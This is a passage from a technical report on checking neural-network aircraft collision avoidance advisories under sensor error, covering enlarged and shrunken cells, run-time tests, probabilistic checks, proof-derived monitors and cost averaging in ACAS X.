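To avoid the repetition, a designer can compute the network's advisories once for each small box and combine the results. The advisories possible in an enlarged cell are at most those found in all the boxes it touches:

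*A*(*c* ⊕ *E*) ⊆ ⋃ *A*(*b*), over all boxes *b* that share a point with *c* ⊕ *E*.

If the boxes fit the enlarged cell exactly, as 49 boxes of 100 ft fit enlarged C, the two sides are equal. Otherwise, the right side may include a few extra advisories from boxes that extend past the enlarged cell. These extras can cause a cell to fail unnecessarily but never to pass wrongly. For HorizontalCAS, the 227 CPU-hours of queries without sensor error had already produced the advisories for every cell. Combining those advisories would have given a cautious answer for the 5% error, or any other position error, with hardly any new queries.

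### Boxes or tighter shapes

A box fits poorly when the error is much larger in one direction than in another. Suppose an intruder is at a range of 5,000 ft and a bearing of 45 degrees, and the range can be wrong by 50 ft and the bearing by 10 degrees. The possible estimates form a thin arc with an area of about 175,000 square feet. If the network's inputs are the distances ahead and to the side, the smallest box around the arc is 1,298 ft on each side and has almost ten times the arc's area. A rectangle tilted to match the arc covers about 307,000 square feet.

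A verifier that works with linear constraints can handle the tilted rectangle because each edge is a straight line. Irfan and colleagues did something similar when they converted boxes in range and bearing for networks with distance inputs. They replaced each curved box with a four-sided shape inside it, so that any counterexample is genuine. For sensor error, the shape must enclose the curved box, or the proof misses the estimates near the edges.

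The arc is exactly a box in the input space of a network that takes range and bearing. But Julian and Kochenderfer changed the inputs to distances, because range and bearing gave loose bounds on where the intruder could move next. If the error is about the same in every direction, a tighter shape gains little. With a circular error of 100 ft, it would reduce the area of enlarged C by only 2%.

### Moving the decision boundary

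Cell D can pass if the designer retrains the network to give strong left from 4,400 ft onwards. The network then always gives strong left for intruders in D, and C still passes because it permits both turns. The designer can do this by labelling each training estimate with an advisory that is permitted in every cell its possible-state set touches.

This only works if the specification permits both advisories in a band at least twice as wide as the error limit. With an error of up to 100 ft and a switch at 4,400 ft, true states from 4,300 to 4,500 ft can produce either advisory, so both must be permitted throughout that range. C permits both over 500 ft, which is more than enough. If C had permitted both advisories only in its last 150 ft, no switch position would have satisfied both cells, and retraining would not have helped.

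Retraining cannot make the network's output constant everywhere, because the output has to change from left to right somewhere. After retraining, the designer must also run the whole procedure again, because the network only approximates its labels.

### Earlier work on local robustness

Before anyone enlarged cells for sensor error, researchers tested these networks for local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if it gives the same output for every input within distance δ of it. At such an input, a sensor error smaller than δ cannot change the advisory. No useful network is locally robust everywhere, because its output changes at every decision boundary, including the correct ones. Researchers therefore looked for regions where the output ought to be constant.

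Gopinath and colleagues chose regions to verify by clustering 2,662,704 inputs with known advisories for one ACAS Xu network. They grouped nearby inputs and split any cluster that contained more than one advisory until none did. This produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input. They then reduced each cluster's radius from its inputs' maximum distance from the centre to their average distance, because the correct advisory is less certain near the edge. Finally, they ran the verifier for up to 12 hours on each of the 40 densest clusters.

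The verifier proved a constant output in 18 of them and found counterexamples in six. After the researchers restricted the search to headings and speeds close to known inputs, counterexamples remained in four. Experts on the system accepted these as real errors but considered them minor borderline cases. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) later reported 125 regions with a constant output and 52 more where the network never gives certain wrong advisories, in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. The second result is weaker but closer to what true-state correctness needs, because it rules out particular advisories without requiring the output to be constant.

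In 2020, Irfan and colleagues covered much more of the input space. Each of their ACAS sXu networks had more than 810,000 training points. They grouped neighbouring points with the same advisory into boxes, typically about 70,000 per network, and sampled 36,375 boxes from 45 networks. If a box contained a counterexample, they split it repeatedly to isolate the faulty part, until the pieces measured 5% of each input's full range. The median share of the volume proved robust was 99.66% across the networks. The share was above 95% for 41 of them, but 67.03% for the worst.

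We can learn little about sensor error from these percentages, because the boxes leave out the decision boundaries. Each box ends at its outermost training points, and nobody tested the gaps between boxes with different advisories. The table has 41 bearing values, so if they are evenly spaced, each gap is 9 degrees wide, or about 790 ft at a range of 5,000 ft. An error of 100 ft can change the advisory only near a boundary, and much of the area near boundaries lies in these gaps.

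*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network gives an unsafe output in a region, instead of using the share of the volume. For an enlarged cell, these limits could distinguish a network that fails at a few unlikely estimates from one that fails at many. But the designer would need to know how likely each estimate is, not only the error set.

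The shape of the region also matters, because Gopinath and colleagues' verifier measured distance by adding up the differences in all the inputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues give an example of a region with a radius of 0.28 in five scaled inputs, where the network always outputs "clear of conflict". One input can differ from its central value by 0.28 if the other four don't differ at all, but if all five differ equally, each can differ by only 0.056. The region fills 1/120 of the box that encloses it, so a designer who treated 0.28 as a separate limit for each input would greatly overstate what the verifier had proved.

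## Testing at run time whether the proof covers the true state

Verification on the ground produces a map of the cells where the network's advisories are acceptable. In flight, the system must decide once a second whether that map covers the aircraft's true state, but it has only an estimate of that state. The simplest check is to look up the estimate in the map. Two published systems do this, both designed for table equivalence, where the true state doesn't matter.

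### Checks on the bare estimate

#### Storing the boxes that failed

The hybrid controller in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* covers encounters with τ = 0, an ownship speed of 438 ft/s and an intruder speed of 414 ft/s. The remaining variables are range, bearing and relative heading, which the lookup table's grid divides into 304,000 boxes. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, so the network passes only if it gives that same advisory throughout the box.

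A fast verifier called DeepPoly checks every box first, which takes about 15 minutes per network. It can prove that a box passes but not that it fails, so two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, check the boxes it leaves unproven, which takes another 48 to 63 hours. The controller stores the limits of each box that still fails. If the estimate lies in a stored box, the controller uses the table. Otherwise, it uses the network.

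Failed boxes are rarer than passed ones, so storing them instead saves memory. The limits of each box are six four-byte numbers, or 24 bytes. The paper reports 974 kB of limits for the network that Katz and colleagues studied, or about 40,600 failed boxes, and about 4 kB for each of two newly trained networks, or roughly 170 boxes each. Christensen and colleagues, summarising the same work, give 162 kB and 39 kB, which would mean about 6,750 and 1,625 failed boxes at 24 bytes each and is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures. The 24 bytes and the totals based on them exclude the table entries that the fallback needs.

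A check against a list of failures, unlike one against a list of passes, must first confirm that the input is inside the partition, because an input outside it is not on the list and would wrongly pass. This matters in practice because the boxes cover only fixed speeds, so an intruder at 300 ft/s is in none of them. The paper argues that the chosen speeds are the worst case "most of the time" and that slower aircraft get similar advisories, which is weaker than a proof. Covering all speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many.

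#### Rounding to the nearest grid point

The Safety Nets of Christensen and colleagues store single inputs instead of boxes. Their HorizontalCAS networks agree with the table at 99.65% of grid points on average, and the exceptions for all 40 networks take up 1.54 MiB. In flight, the system rounds the estimate to the nearest grid point. If that point is among the exceptions, the system gives the stored advisory. Otherwise, it gives the network's output at that point. This takes about 20 microseconds on a desktop processor.

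Rounding to the grid also adds error. The grid has 41 bearings, so if they are evenly spaced from −180 to 180 degrees, rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 5,000 ft, a 4.5-degree change moves the intruder about 390 ft sideways, more than the 304 ft accuracy radius in the US rule for position reports. Rounding can also change the relative heading by up to 4.5 degrees.

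Let *r* be the rounding error and *R* the set of all rounding errors. The network's input is then *x* + *e* + *r*, and its total error lies in *E* ⊕ *R*. A check that receives only the rounded estimate must use this larger set to work out where the intruder could be. If the check also has the unrounded estimate, it can compute the possible-state set from *E* alone and test whether the advisory is permitted for those states. Rounding then affects only which advisory the system gives, and the check examines that advisory directly.

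Rounding helps with a proof before flight, because the network receives only a finite number of inputs. To test the enlarged-cell condition, the designer lists the grid points to which estimates in *c* ⊕ *E* can round and looks up the system's advisory at each. HorizontalCAS has 40 × 53,792, or 2.15 million, such inputs, and evaluating them all at 20 microseconds each takes 43 seconds, whereas the verifier needed roughly 22,700 CPU-hours to handle a 5% position error without rounding. The result covers every true state in the cell, provided that *P*(*c*) does. However, an estimate may round to a point well outside the enlarged cell, so more cells are likely to fail.

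### Three ways to use the possible-state set

A check that allows for sensor error has to consider all of *S*(*x̂*), which contains the true state as long as the error bound holds. Three tests are obvious candidates, but one of them is unsound.

We can compare them using cells C and D again, with errors of up to 100 ft in each coordinate. This time the network gives weak left up to 4,500 ft ahead and strong left from there on. C permits both turns and D permits only strong left, so both cells are verified in the ordinary sense.

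#### The single-cell test

The strictest test passes if the whole possible-state set fits inside one verified cell *c*. It is sound for the following reasons.

1. The true state *x* is in *S*(*x̂*), so it is in *c*.
2. An error of zero is possible, so the estimate *x̂* is also in *S*(*x̂*) and therefore in *c*.
3. Since *c* is verified, *N*(*x̂*) ∈ *A*(*c*) ⊆ *P*(*c*), and every advisory in *P*(*c*) is acceptable for *x*.

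The second step needs care if the designer has shifted *E* to allow for delay. If every position report is late, *E* may not contain zero, in which case the check must separately confirm that the estimate is in *c*.

#### The all-verified test

A looser test passes if every cell that the set of possible states touches is verified, even if no single cell contains the whole set. This seems reasonable because the true state must then be in a verified cell.

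But suppose the estimate is 4,450 ft ahead and 1,250 ft to the side. The possible-state set touches C and D, which are both verified, so the test passes and the ownship begins a weak left turn. If the intruder is actually 4,520 ft ahead, the true state is in D, where only a strong left is acceptable. The proof for D doesn't cover this advisory, because it covers only the advisories the network gives for inputs in D, and this input was in C.

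The hybrid controller's check would have the same fault if a designer adapted it to reject an estimate only when its set of possible states touches a stored box.

The test becomes sound if every touched cell has passed the enlarged-cell condition, because the run-time condition then holds too. In the example, D fails the enlarged-cell condition because enlarged D begins at 4,400 ft, where the network still gives weak left. The stricter test therefore rejects the estimate at 4,450 ft.

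#### The run-time condition

The remaining test is the run-time condition itself, which requires every touched cell to permit the advisory and is sound by the earlier proof.

The table applies the tests to four estimates, all 1,250 ft to the side. It assumes that C passes the enlarged-cell condition.

| Estimate, ft ahead | Advisory | Single-cell test | All touched cells verified | All touched cells verified when enlarged | Run-time condition |
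|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | weak left | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| 4,450 | weak left | fails | passes wrongly | fails | fails |
| 4,550 | strong left | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| 4,700 | strong left | passes | passes | fails | passes |

The advisories at 4,550 and 4,700 ft are correct for every possible state. The enlarged-cell version still rejects both, because estimates of less than 4,500 ft caused all of D to fail. The single-cell test accepts 4,700 ft but rejects 4,550 ft, where the set of possible states crosses the boundary.

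Among the sound tests, the run-time condition rejects the fewest estimates. It accepts every estimate that the enlarged-cell version accepts. It also accepts every estimate that passes the single-cell test, because the possible-state set then touches only one cell, and that cell permits the advisory. The run-time condition can still reject a harmless advisory, because *P*(*c*) reflects the worst state in the cell and the possible-state set may contain only better states.

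### What the tests cost

#### Shrunken cells

The single-cell test needs almost no computation in flight. For each verified cell, the designer works out in advance the part in which an estimate guarantees that the true state is in the same cell. If the error in input *i* lies between −*a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, the limits of this shrunken cell are

[*l*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ].

The check then compares the estimate with these limits instead of the original ones. The margins are on the opposite sides from the enlarged cell's. For example, late reports of an approaching intruder widen an enlarged cell on its far side but trim a shrunken cell on its near side.

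Cell C shrinks from 500 ft by 500 ft to 300 ft by 300 ft, which is 36% of its original area. In general, a cell with width *w* in each of *n* inputs and a margin *m* on each side keeps (1 − 2*m*/*w*)ⁿ of its volume.

| Margin as a share of cell width | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| 20% (as for C) | 36% | 22% | 7.8% |
| 30% | 16% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

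So if estimates were spread evenly, a system with five inputs and the same ratio of error to cell width as C would fail the check for more than 92% of the estimates in verified cells. For the same error, smaller cells raise the failure rate. A HorizontalCAS cell 100 ft wide cannot contain a possible-state set 200 ft wide, even if all its neighbours are verified.

The designer can recover some of this loss by merging cells after verification. Two neighbouring cells can merge if every advisory the network gives in either cell is permitted in both. Two cells of C's size, merged side by side, keep a region of 800 ft by 300 ft, or 48% of their combined area. C and D cannot merge because the network gives weak left in C, and weak left isn't permitted in D.

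The loss can be larger for regions that aren't boxes. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a region of radius 0.28 in which the errors in the five scaled inputs add up. If each input can be wrong by 0.02, the radius falls from 0.28 to 0.18, and the region keeps 11% of its volume. If each can be wrong by 0.056, only the central point is left.

#### Counting and storing the touched cells

The run-time condition avoids this loss, but checking it means examining several cells each time. A possible-state set narrower than a cell can cross one cell boundary along each input, so with *n* inputs it touches up to 2ⁿ cells, or 4 for two inputs and 32 for five. A set of width *s* touches at most ⌈*s*/*w*⌉ + 1 cells of width *w* along each input, not counting cells it meets only at an edge. With an error of ±5% at a range of 10,000 ft, the set is 1,000 ft wide and can touch 11 × 11 = 121 HorizontalCAS cells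 at each heading.

An uncertain τ multiplies the count again. When τ could be anywhere between 33 and 100 seconds, any of five networks may apply to the true state, with 32 cells to check for each, for a total of 160. This is still very little work for a computer that has a whole second. The permitted advisories for a cell fit in five bits, one for each advisory, so the check looks at one bit in each of up to 160 short entries.

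Memory is a bigger obstacle. If the permitted advisories of HorizontalCAS depended on τ and the previous advisory as well as the cell, a full record for its 74.1 million cells would contain

74.1 million × 40 × 5 bits ≈ 1.85 GB.

The reduced ACAS Xu table that the networks were meant to replace takes just over 2 GB. The enlarged-cell version of the all-verified test needs one bit per cell for each network, or about 370 MB in total. It needs much less if few cells fail and the system stores only those. For the run-time condition, the designer can use larger cells, compress the record by grouping neighbours with the same permitted advisories, or compute the permitted advisories in flight from a formula, such as the one Jeannin and colleagues derived for climbs and descents.

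If *E* is fixed, the designer can also combine the cells before flight, so that the flight computer needs one lookup per check. For each small box of estimates, the designer finds every cell that the possible-state set of any estimate in the box could touch, and keeps only the advisories permitted in all of those cells. In the example, estimates between 4,400 and 4,500 ft can come from intruders as far as 4,600 ft ahead, so only strong left remains. Estimates between 4,300 and 4,400 ft can come only from intruders in C, so both turns remain.

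#### Why a constant-output test is slower

Testing for a constant output avoids storing permitted advisories, but it requires a proof about the network for each estimate. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to try such proofs around five arbitrary points. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds when each scaled input could vary by 0.01, but 14,560 seconds when it could vary by 0.1. Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019), in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, cite a later tool that verified a class of properties about 200 times faster than Reluplex. With that speedup, the longer proof would still take over a minute.

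### When the region is smaller than the sensor error

A proven region can be useful for testing a network but too small for any run-time check. For example, Property 3 of Katz and colleagues is that the network never gives "clear of conflict" for an intruder in the following region.

| Input | Limits |
|---|---|
| Range | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
| Bearing | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees either side) |
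| Relative heading | at least 3.10 radians (177.6 degrees) |
| Ownship speed | at least 980 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | at least 960 ft/s |

The intruder is almost directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applies in 28,156 seconds, about 11 minutes per network.

If the intruder's reported position can be wrong by 304 ft, the largest accuracy radius the US rule allows, its possible positions form a circle 608 ft across. The proven region is 300 ft deep and at most 216 ft wide, so the circle cannot fit and no estimate can pass the single-cell test, even if the ownship's position and both speeds are known exactly. The largest circle that fits has a radius of about 102 ft, and with an error that large, only an estimate 1,698 ft straight ahead passes.

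The relative heading causes the same problem. The region covers only 2.4 degrees of heading, from 177.6 degrees to 180 degrees, which is exactly head-on. A velocity error of 33 ft/s can turn the apparent direction of an intruder flying at 960 ft/s by 2 degrees either way, so the possible headings span 3.9 degrees. An intruder approaching exactly head-on is at the edge of the region. If its heading is slightly to the other side, the angle wraps round to about −180 degrees, which the property doesn't cover.

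Enlarging the region before verification would give a more useful result. An intruder in the original region could produce estimates with a range from 1,196 to 2,104 ft and a bearing of up to 0.264 radians, or 15 degrees, on either side. A box containing these estimates has 13 times the area of the original in range and bearing, and it needs wider heading and speed limits too. If verification showed that the network never gives "clear of conflict" in this box, the network would never give it for an intruder in the original region while the error bound holds, and this guarantee would need no run-time check. However, the network may well fail somewhere in a box that size, and the property does not specify which way to turn.

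### A probabilistic test

All these tests reject an advisory if it is wrong for even one possible state. A probabilistic test allows a small chance that the advisory is wrong. It adds up the probabilities that the true state lies in each cell where the advisory is not permitted, and accepts the advisory if the total is below a chosen limit.

Suppose the error in the distance ahead is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 50 ft, and the estimate is 4,450 ft. The far face of C is one standard deviation away, so there is about a 16% chance that the intruder is beyond it. If the network gives weak left, which D doesn't permit, the advisory has about a 16% chance of being wrong. If it gives strong left, an intruder beyond the face is not a problem because both cells permit that turn.

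The distance that an estimate must keep from the face depends on the limit.

| Accepted probability of lying beyond the far face | Required distance from the face |
|---|---|
| 5% | 82 ft |
| 1% | 116 ft |
| 0.1% | 155 ft |
| one in ten million | 260 ft |

C is 500 ft deep, so its centre is 250 ft from the far face. At one in ten million, a weak left would fail everywhere in the far half of the cell. A Gaussian is also least reliable this far from its mean.

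With more inputs, there are more faces that the error can cross, so the true state is less likely to be in the same cell as the estimate. Suppose the estimate is one standard deviation inside one face in each of five inputs, the errors are independent, and the other faces are far away. The chance that the true state is in the same cell is then only 0.841⁵ = 42%.

The test needs the spread of true states for a given estimate, but a sensor specification usually gives the spread of readings for a given true state. The two spreads agree if the intruder is about equally likely to be anywhere nearby, but not if, for example, traffic usually keeps to one side of the boundary. A Kalman filter is designed to compute the spread of true states from its prediction and the new measurement, but the result is correct only if the filter's noise levels and motion model are.

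ACAS X already represents uncertainty as a set of weighted samples, so the sum is easy to compute. The check finds each sample's cell and adds up the weights of the samples whose cells don't permit the advisory. The number of samples limits how small a risk the check can detect. With 100 equally weighted samples, the smallest nonzero total is 1%, so a total of zero doesn't show that the risk is as low as one in ten million.

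#### Computing the probability before flight

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the probability that one ACAS Xu network gives each of its five advisories when its inputs are noisy. It takes 25 random inputs to the network and varies the range and bearing by up to 5% of their full extent, which is 18 degrees for the bearing. These 125 problems took 21 seconds each on average and 209 seconds at most, compared with a reported average of 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner.

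The calculation is too slow to run every second in flight, but a designer could run it in advance on enlarged cells to find out how often noise leads to an advisory that is not permitted. The result is an average over the assumed errors for a cell, so it does not establish whether the advisory just given is safe, as the run-time check must.

Sampling methods can require less computation, but their estimates have no guaranteed bounds. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) estimates the probability that noisy inputs activate a particular pattern of nodes in an ACAS Xu network. The network tested had one hidden layer of five nodes, while the usual ACAS Xu networks have 300 nodes.

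### Monitors derived from a safety proof

The tests above rely on cells and a network. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, instead start from a mathematical model of the whole system, including its motion, and a proof that the model stays safe. A hybrid system combines discrete control decisions with continuous motion, and it is partially observable if some quantities can be measured only with error. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor tests whether the real system still behaves like the model in the proof.

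The proof uses an invariant *J*, a condition that implies safety now and remains true through every control cycle of the model. The sensor error is at most Δ. The work is divided between the ground and the flight:

- On the ground, the designer proves that if *J* holds for every true value within Δ of one measurement, it also holds for every true value within Δ of the next, whatever the model does in between.
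- In flight, the monitor checks whether at least one true value within Δ of the last measurement could have led, under the model, to the new measurement.

It may seem that the flight check should also cover every possible value. One is enough, for the following reasons.

1. *J* holds for every value near the last measurement, including the one the monitor found.
2. The model can get from that value to the new measurement, so by the proof on the ground, *J* holds for every value near the new measurement.
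3. The true value is within Δ of the new measurement, so *J* holds for it.

The aircraft need not have followed the path that the monitor found.

Mitsch and Platzer apply this to two aircraft flying at constant speeds. The intruder flies straight, and the ownship either flies straight or turns in a circle. A formula defines when each action is safe for a given intruder speed. Because the ownship measures that speed with an error, the controller may choose an action only if the formula holds for every speed within Δ of the measurement. This serves the same purpose as the run-time condition but uses a formula instead of stored cells, which removes the memory problem.

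#### Detecting gradual drift

A monitor that compares only successive measurements can miss a slow drift. Two readings of a constant speed may differ by up to 2Δ, and the monitor estimates the true value from scratch at each step. So over *n* steps, a total change of up to 2Δ(*n* + 1) can go undetected, which is 20Δ after nine steps. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a rolling estimator, which tracks the range of true values consistent with all readings so far.

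An example with invented readings shows the difference. The intruder's speed is constant, and each reading may be wrong by up to 10 ft/s.

| Reading | Change from the last reading | Comparison of successive readings | Speeds consistent with all readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft/s | none | no comparison yet | 490–510 ft/s |
| 512 ft/s | 12 ft/s | passes | 502–510 ft/s |
| 521 ft/s | 9 ft/s | passes | none |

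This is set-membership estimation for a constant quantity. An empty range shows that either a reading was wrong by more than 10 ft/s or the intruder changed speed. The rolling range also narrows as readings arrive, so the controller has fewer possible speeds to allow for.

The guarantee assumes that sensor error never exceeds its limit, and the monitor, like a tracker, cannot detect a constant bias. Mitsch and Platzer leave outliers and sensor faults to sensor fusion, the earlier stage that combines data from several sensors.

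#### From the model to a network

These monitors are small. The flight monitor, with sensor error included, has 169 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations. Mitsch and Platzer also simulated monitors for other systems with random sensor errors. In a train-control example, every step the monitor accepted was consistent with the model, and it raised alarms on about 2% of the steps that should have passed. In a water-tank example, about 6% of the accepted steps should have raised an alarm. This is compatible with the theorem, because a step can depart from the model and still leave *J* true for every value near the measurement.

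The flight model is much simpler than an ACAS X encounter. Its safety condition requires only that the two aircraft never occupy the same point, which is much weaker than avoiding an NMAC. The model also excludes intruders that turn, so the monitor may reject behaviour that a collision avoidance system must routinely handle.

The model's controller is also a set of formulas, not a neural network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) connect the two with a method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a proof that a range of control actions is safe and derives properties that a neural-network verifier can check. If a network has those properties, the safety proof applies to it no matter how long the system runs. To cover sensor error, the actions in that range would have to be safe for every true value near the measurement, as in the flight example with an uncertain intruder speed.

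Both methods need a precise model of the surroundings. *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty* (2025) addresses cases where none is available and the monitor has only partial information about the state. A learning algorithm builds the monitor using a procedure that classifies particular observations and checks whether a candidate monitor is correct, so the monitor is only as reliable as that procedure. The paper applies this method to uncertainty described by Markov decision processes, the kind of model behind the ACAS X tables, and reports initial results.

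## Acting when membership cannot be confirmed

When the run-time test fails, the system has about a second to find another way to advise the pilot. The hybrid controller and the Safety Nets switch to stored entries from the lookup table. This corrects the network's mistakes in copying the table but not sensor error, because the table receives the same estimate. In the example with cells C and D, the table can return the same wrong turn as the network.

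Sensor error also tends to cause failures where the table is least reliable. If the touched cells permit different advisories, the estimate is probably near a point where the table's advisory changes. The table can be more useful if it stores the expected cost of every advisory and the tracker supplies several possible states.

### An advisory that every touched cell permits

A failed run-time condition rules out the network's advisory, but another one may pass. The system can look for it in the intersection

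⋂ *P*(*c*), over all cells *c* that touch *S*(*x̂*).

For an estimate of 4,450 ft, only strong left is permitted in both C and D, so the system issues strong left. The earlier proof still holds because it did not depend on the network choosing the advisory. The system must then record strong left as the previous advisory, since that value determines which network is used next. The drawback is a harder turn than necessary whenever the intruder is in C.

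The intersection can also be empty, leaving no allowed action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens to a simulated wheeled robot that follows a taxiway centreline in place of an aircraft. A neural network uses camera images to sort the robot's position into five bands and its heading into three. Conformal prediction turns each result into a set of states that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. A filter called a shield then allows only the actions that are safe enough in every state in the set.

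Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But it also enlarged the sets, so the robot got stuck more often because the shield had no action left to allow. Compared with a shield that used only the single best estimate from the camera, the robot was more likely to complete its run at 95% but less likely to at the higher settings, because it got stuck so often. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck robot could take another reading, go straight, alert a human operator or halt, though an aircraft in flight could not halt.

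One way to get stuck less often is to accept an action that is probably permitted. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, require this probability to reach a threshold. They use labelled data to estimate an interval for each of the camera's error rates, and the probability must reach the threshold for all rates within these intervals. Suppose the probability that the intruder is in D is then between 2% and 6%. Weak left is permitted with a probability of 94% to 98%, so it fails a 95% threshold, although the midpoint of 96% would pass.

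Scarbro and Mangal found in simulations of four tasks that requiring an action to be permitted in every possible state can be too cautious to be usable. Their method is sound but too slow for the largest models they tried. A 95% threshold can also rule out every action. If there is a 60% chance that only strong left is acceptable and a 40% chance that only strong right is, neither action meets the threshold.

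### Waiting for a better measurement

More measurements could shrink the set of possible states until it overlaps only one cell. The review by Katz and colleagues explains that TCAS, the system airliners carry today, interrogates transponders every five seconds or every second, depending on the threat. It shares the radio channel with air traffic control, which limits how often it can interrogate them. In a serious encounter, TCAS is already measuring at the higher rate.

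For an estimate of 4,450 ft, the error bound would have to fall from 100 ft to below 50 ft to place the intruder in C. Halving a random error by averaging takes four independent readings, which means waiting three more seconds. Two aircraft closing at 852 ft/s cover 2,556 ft in that time, which leaves them less than 1,900 ft apart. Waiting makes more sense in a slow encounter or when a second sensor can provide a reading immediately. However, repeated readings from the same sensor never remove a constant bias.

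### Giving no advisory

Katz and colleagues report that TCAS withholds its advisory when it is highly uncertain about an intruder's track. This avoids sending the pilot the wrong way and making a harmless encounter dangerous. But an uncertain track may still belong to an aircraft on a collision course. In the example, neither C nor D permits "clear of conflict", so withholding the turn is wrong wherever the intruder is.

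Waiting can be the best choice for other reasons. When two aircraft are in level flight at nearly the same altitude, the optimal table may delay an advisory until it is clearer which of them will end up higher. It may also give no advisory when a collision is imminent and no manoeuvre can prevent it. Both choices come from comparing the consequences of waiting with those of acting, which a rule that suppresses advisories for every uncertain track does not do.

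### Averaging over the possible states

ACAS X makes this comparison with a method called QMDP, whose name combines MDP, for Markov decision process, with *Q*, the usual symbol for the value of an action in a state. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe it in an early version of the system:

1. Before flight, dynamic programming computes the expected cost *J*(*s*, *a*) of each advisory *a* in each state *s*, as if the system always knew the state.
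2. In flight, the tracker supplies several possible states. Each has a weight *b*(*s*), and the weights add up to 1.
3. For each advisory, the system computes the average cost Σ *b*(*s*) *J*(*s*, *a*).
4. It issues the advisory with the lowest average.

Averaging over sampled states accounts for a dangerous state even when a safe one is slightly more likely, provided that the samples include the dangerous state. Looking up only the most likely state would be simpler, but it would ignore the danger in that case. To save computing time, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos sampled over the horizontal geometry but used only the most likely values for the intruder's altitude and climb rate, so the average left out the uncertainty about those two quantities.

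#### When the average and the worst case disagree

Suppose the samples put 70% of the weight on C and 30% on D, with the following invented costs.

| Advisory | Cost in C | Cost in D | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left | 10 | 100 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37 | 100 |
| Strong left | 40 | 45 | 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 45 = 41.5 | 45 |

Averaging selects weak left, while minimising the worst case selects strong left. The run-time condition rules out weak left because D does not permit it. Averaging carries a 30% chance of giving an unacceptable advisory, in return for a lower penalty the rest of the time.

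How cautious an action we choose by averaging depends on the costs. If weak left cost 120 in D instead of 100, its average cost would be 43, and strong left would have the lowest average. With the original costs, strong left has the lowest average once the weight on D exceeds 30/85, or about 35%.

#### When the average is best at neither sample

Averaging can also produce an advisory that the system would not give for any of the samples, for example when the intruder is equally likely to be in either of two positions.

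| Advisory | Cost at position 1 | Cost at position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Right | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The best advisory is left at position 1 and right at position 2, but none has the lowest average.

Proofs about single inputs therefore do not cover averaged outputs. Even if a verifier proved that a network never gives "none" anywhere in the two cells that contain these positions, a system that averages the network's costs could still give it. The same applies to the Reluplex proof that the networks never give "clear of conflict" to a close, head-on intruder. The proof shows that some other advisory always has a lower cost, but it may be a different advisory at different points.

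A proof still holds when scores are averaged over samples if it compares the same two advisories throughout. If strong left has a lower score than "clear of conflict" at every sample, it also has a lower average, so the system, which picks the lowest average, will not choose "clear of conflict". Likewise, an advisory with the lowest score at every sample has the lowest average. A verifier can check such comparisons over a region, but the samples must all lie inside it. The run-time condition needs no change, because it tests the advisory the system is about to issue, however the system chose it.

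Minimising the worst case would also pick "none" here. ACAS X takes the worst case when there are several intruders, and Katz and colleagues show that it may choose no manoeuvre when two aircraft are equally close on opposite sides. The advisory has to suit both of those intruders because both are real, whereas only one of the positions in the table above is real.

#### Uncertainty that lasts

"None" scores well partly because the table's values were computed as if the true state would be known a second later, when the system could turn the right way. If the next estimate is just as ambiguous, the system may wait again. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that QMDP tends to fail when some actions would greatly reduce uncertainty, because it ignores that benefit. They expected this to matter little in their system, since the choice of advisory hardly affects how well the system can measure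 the intruder.

Planning for future uncertainty may matter more for a camera, which can lose sight of the intruder or need a manoeuvre to work out its range. Bai, Hsu and colleagues do this in *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*. Their algorithm produces a graph in which each node is a manoeuvre and each sensor reading leads to the next node. In simulation, it cut collision risk by up to 70 times compared with earlier models. But those models kept the aircraft in a two-dimensional plane and used a coarse grid, while the new models allowed turns, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of planning for future uncertainty.

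#### The case for averaging

A system that guards against every possibility alerts too often. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that excessive alerts disrupt traffic, can send an aircraft towards a third one, and make pilots less likely to comply. They therefore assign a penalty of 0.01 to each alert and 1 to a near mid-air collision (NMAC), so an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point, ignoring the penalties for later changes. Bai and colleagues' model assigns a penalty of 10,000 to an NMAC and 0.1 to each time step spent manoeuvring, so it allows far more manoeuvring to prevent a collision.

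With averaging, an unlikely state adds little to the total unless its penalty is very high. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared their system with TCAS in encounters drawn from a detailed model of air traffic. The noisy sensor's errors had standard deviations of 50 ft in range and 10 degrees in bearing.

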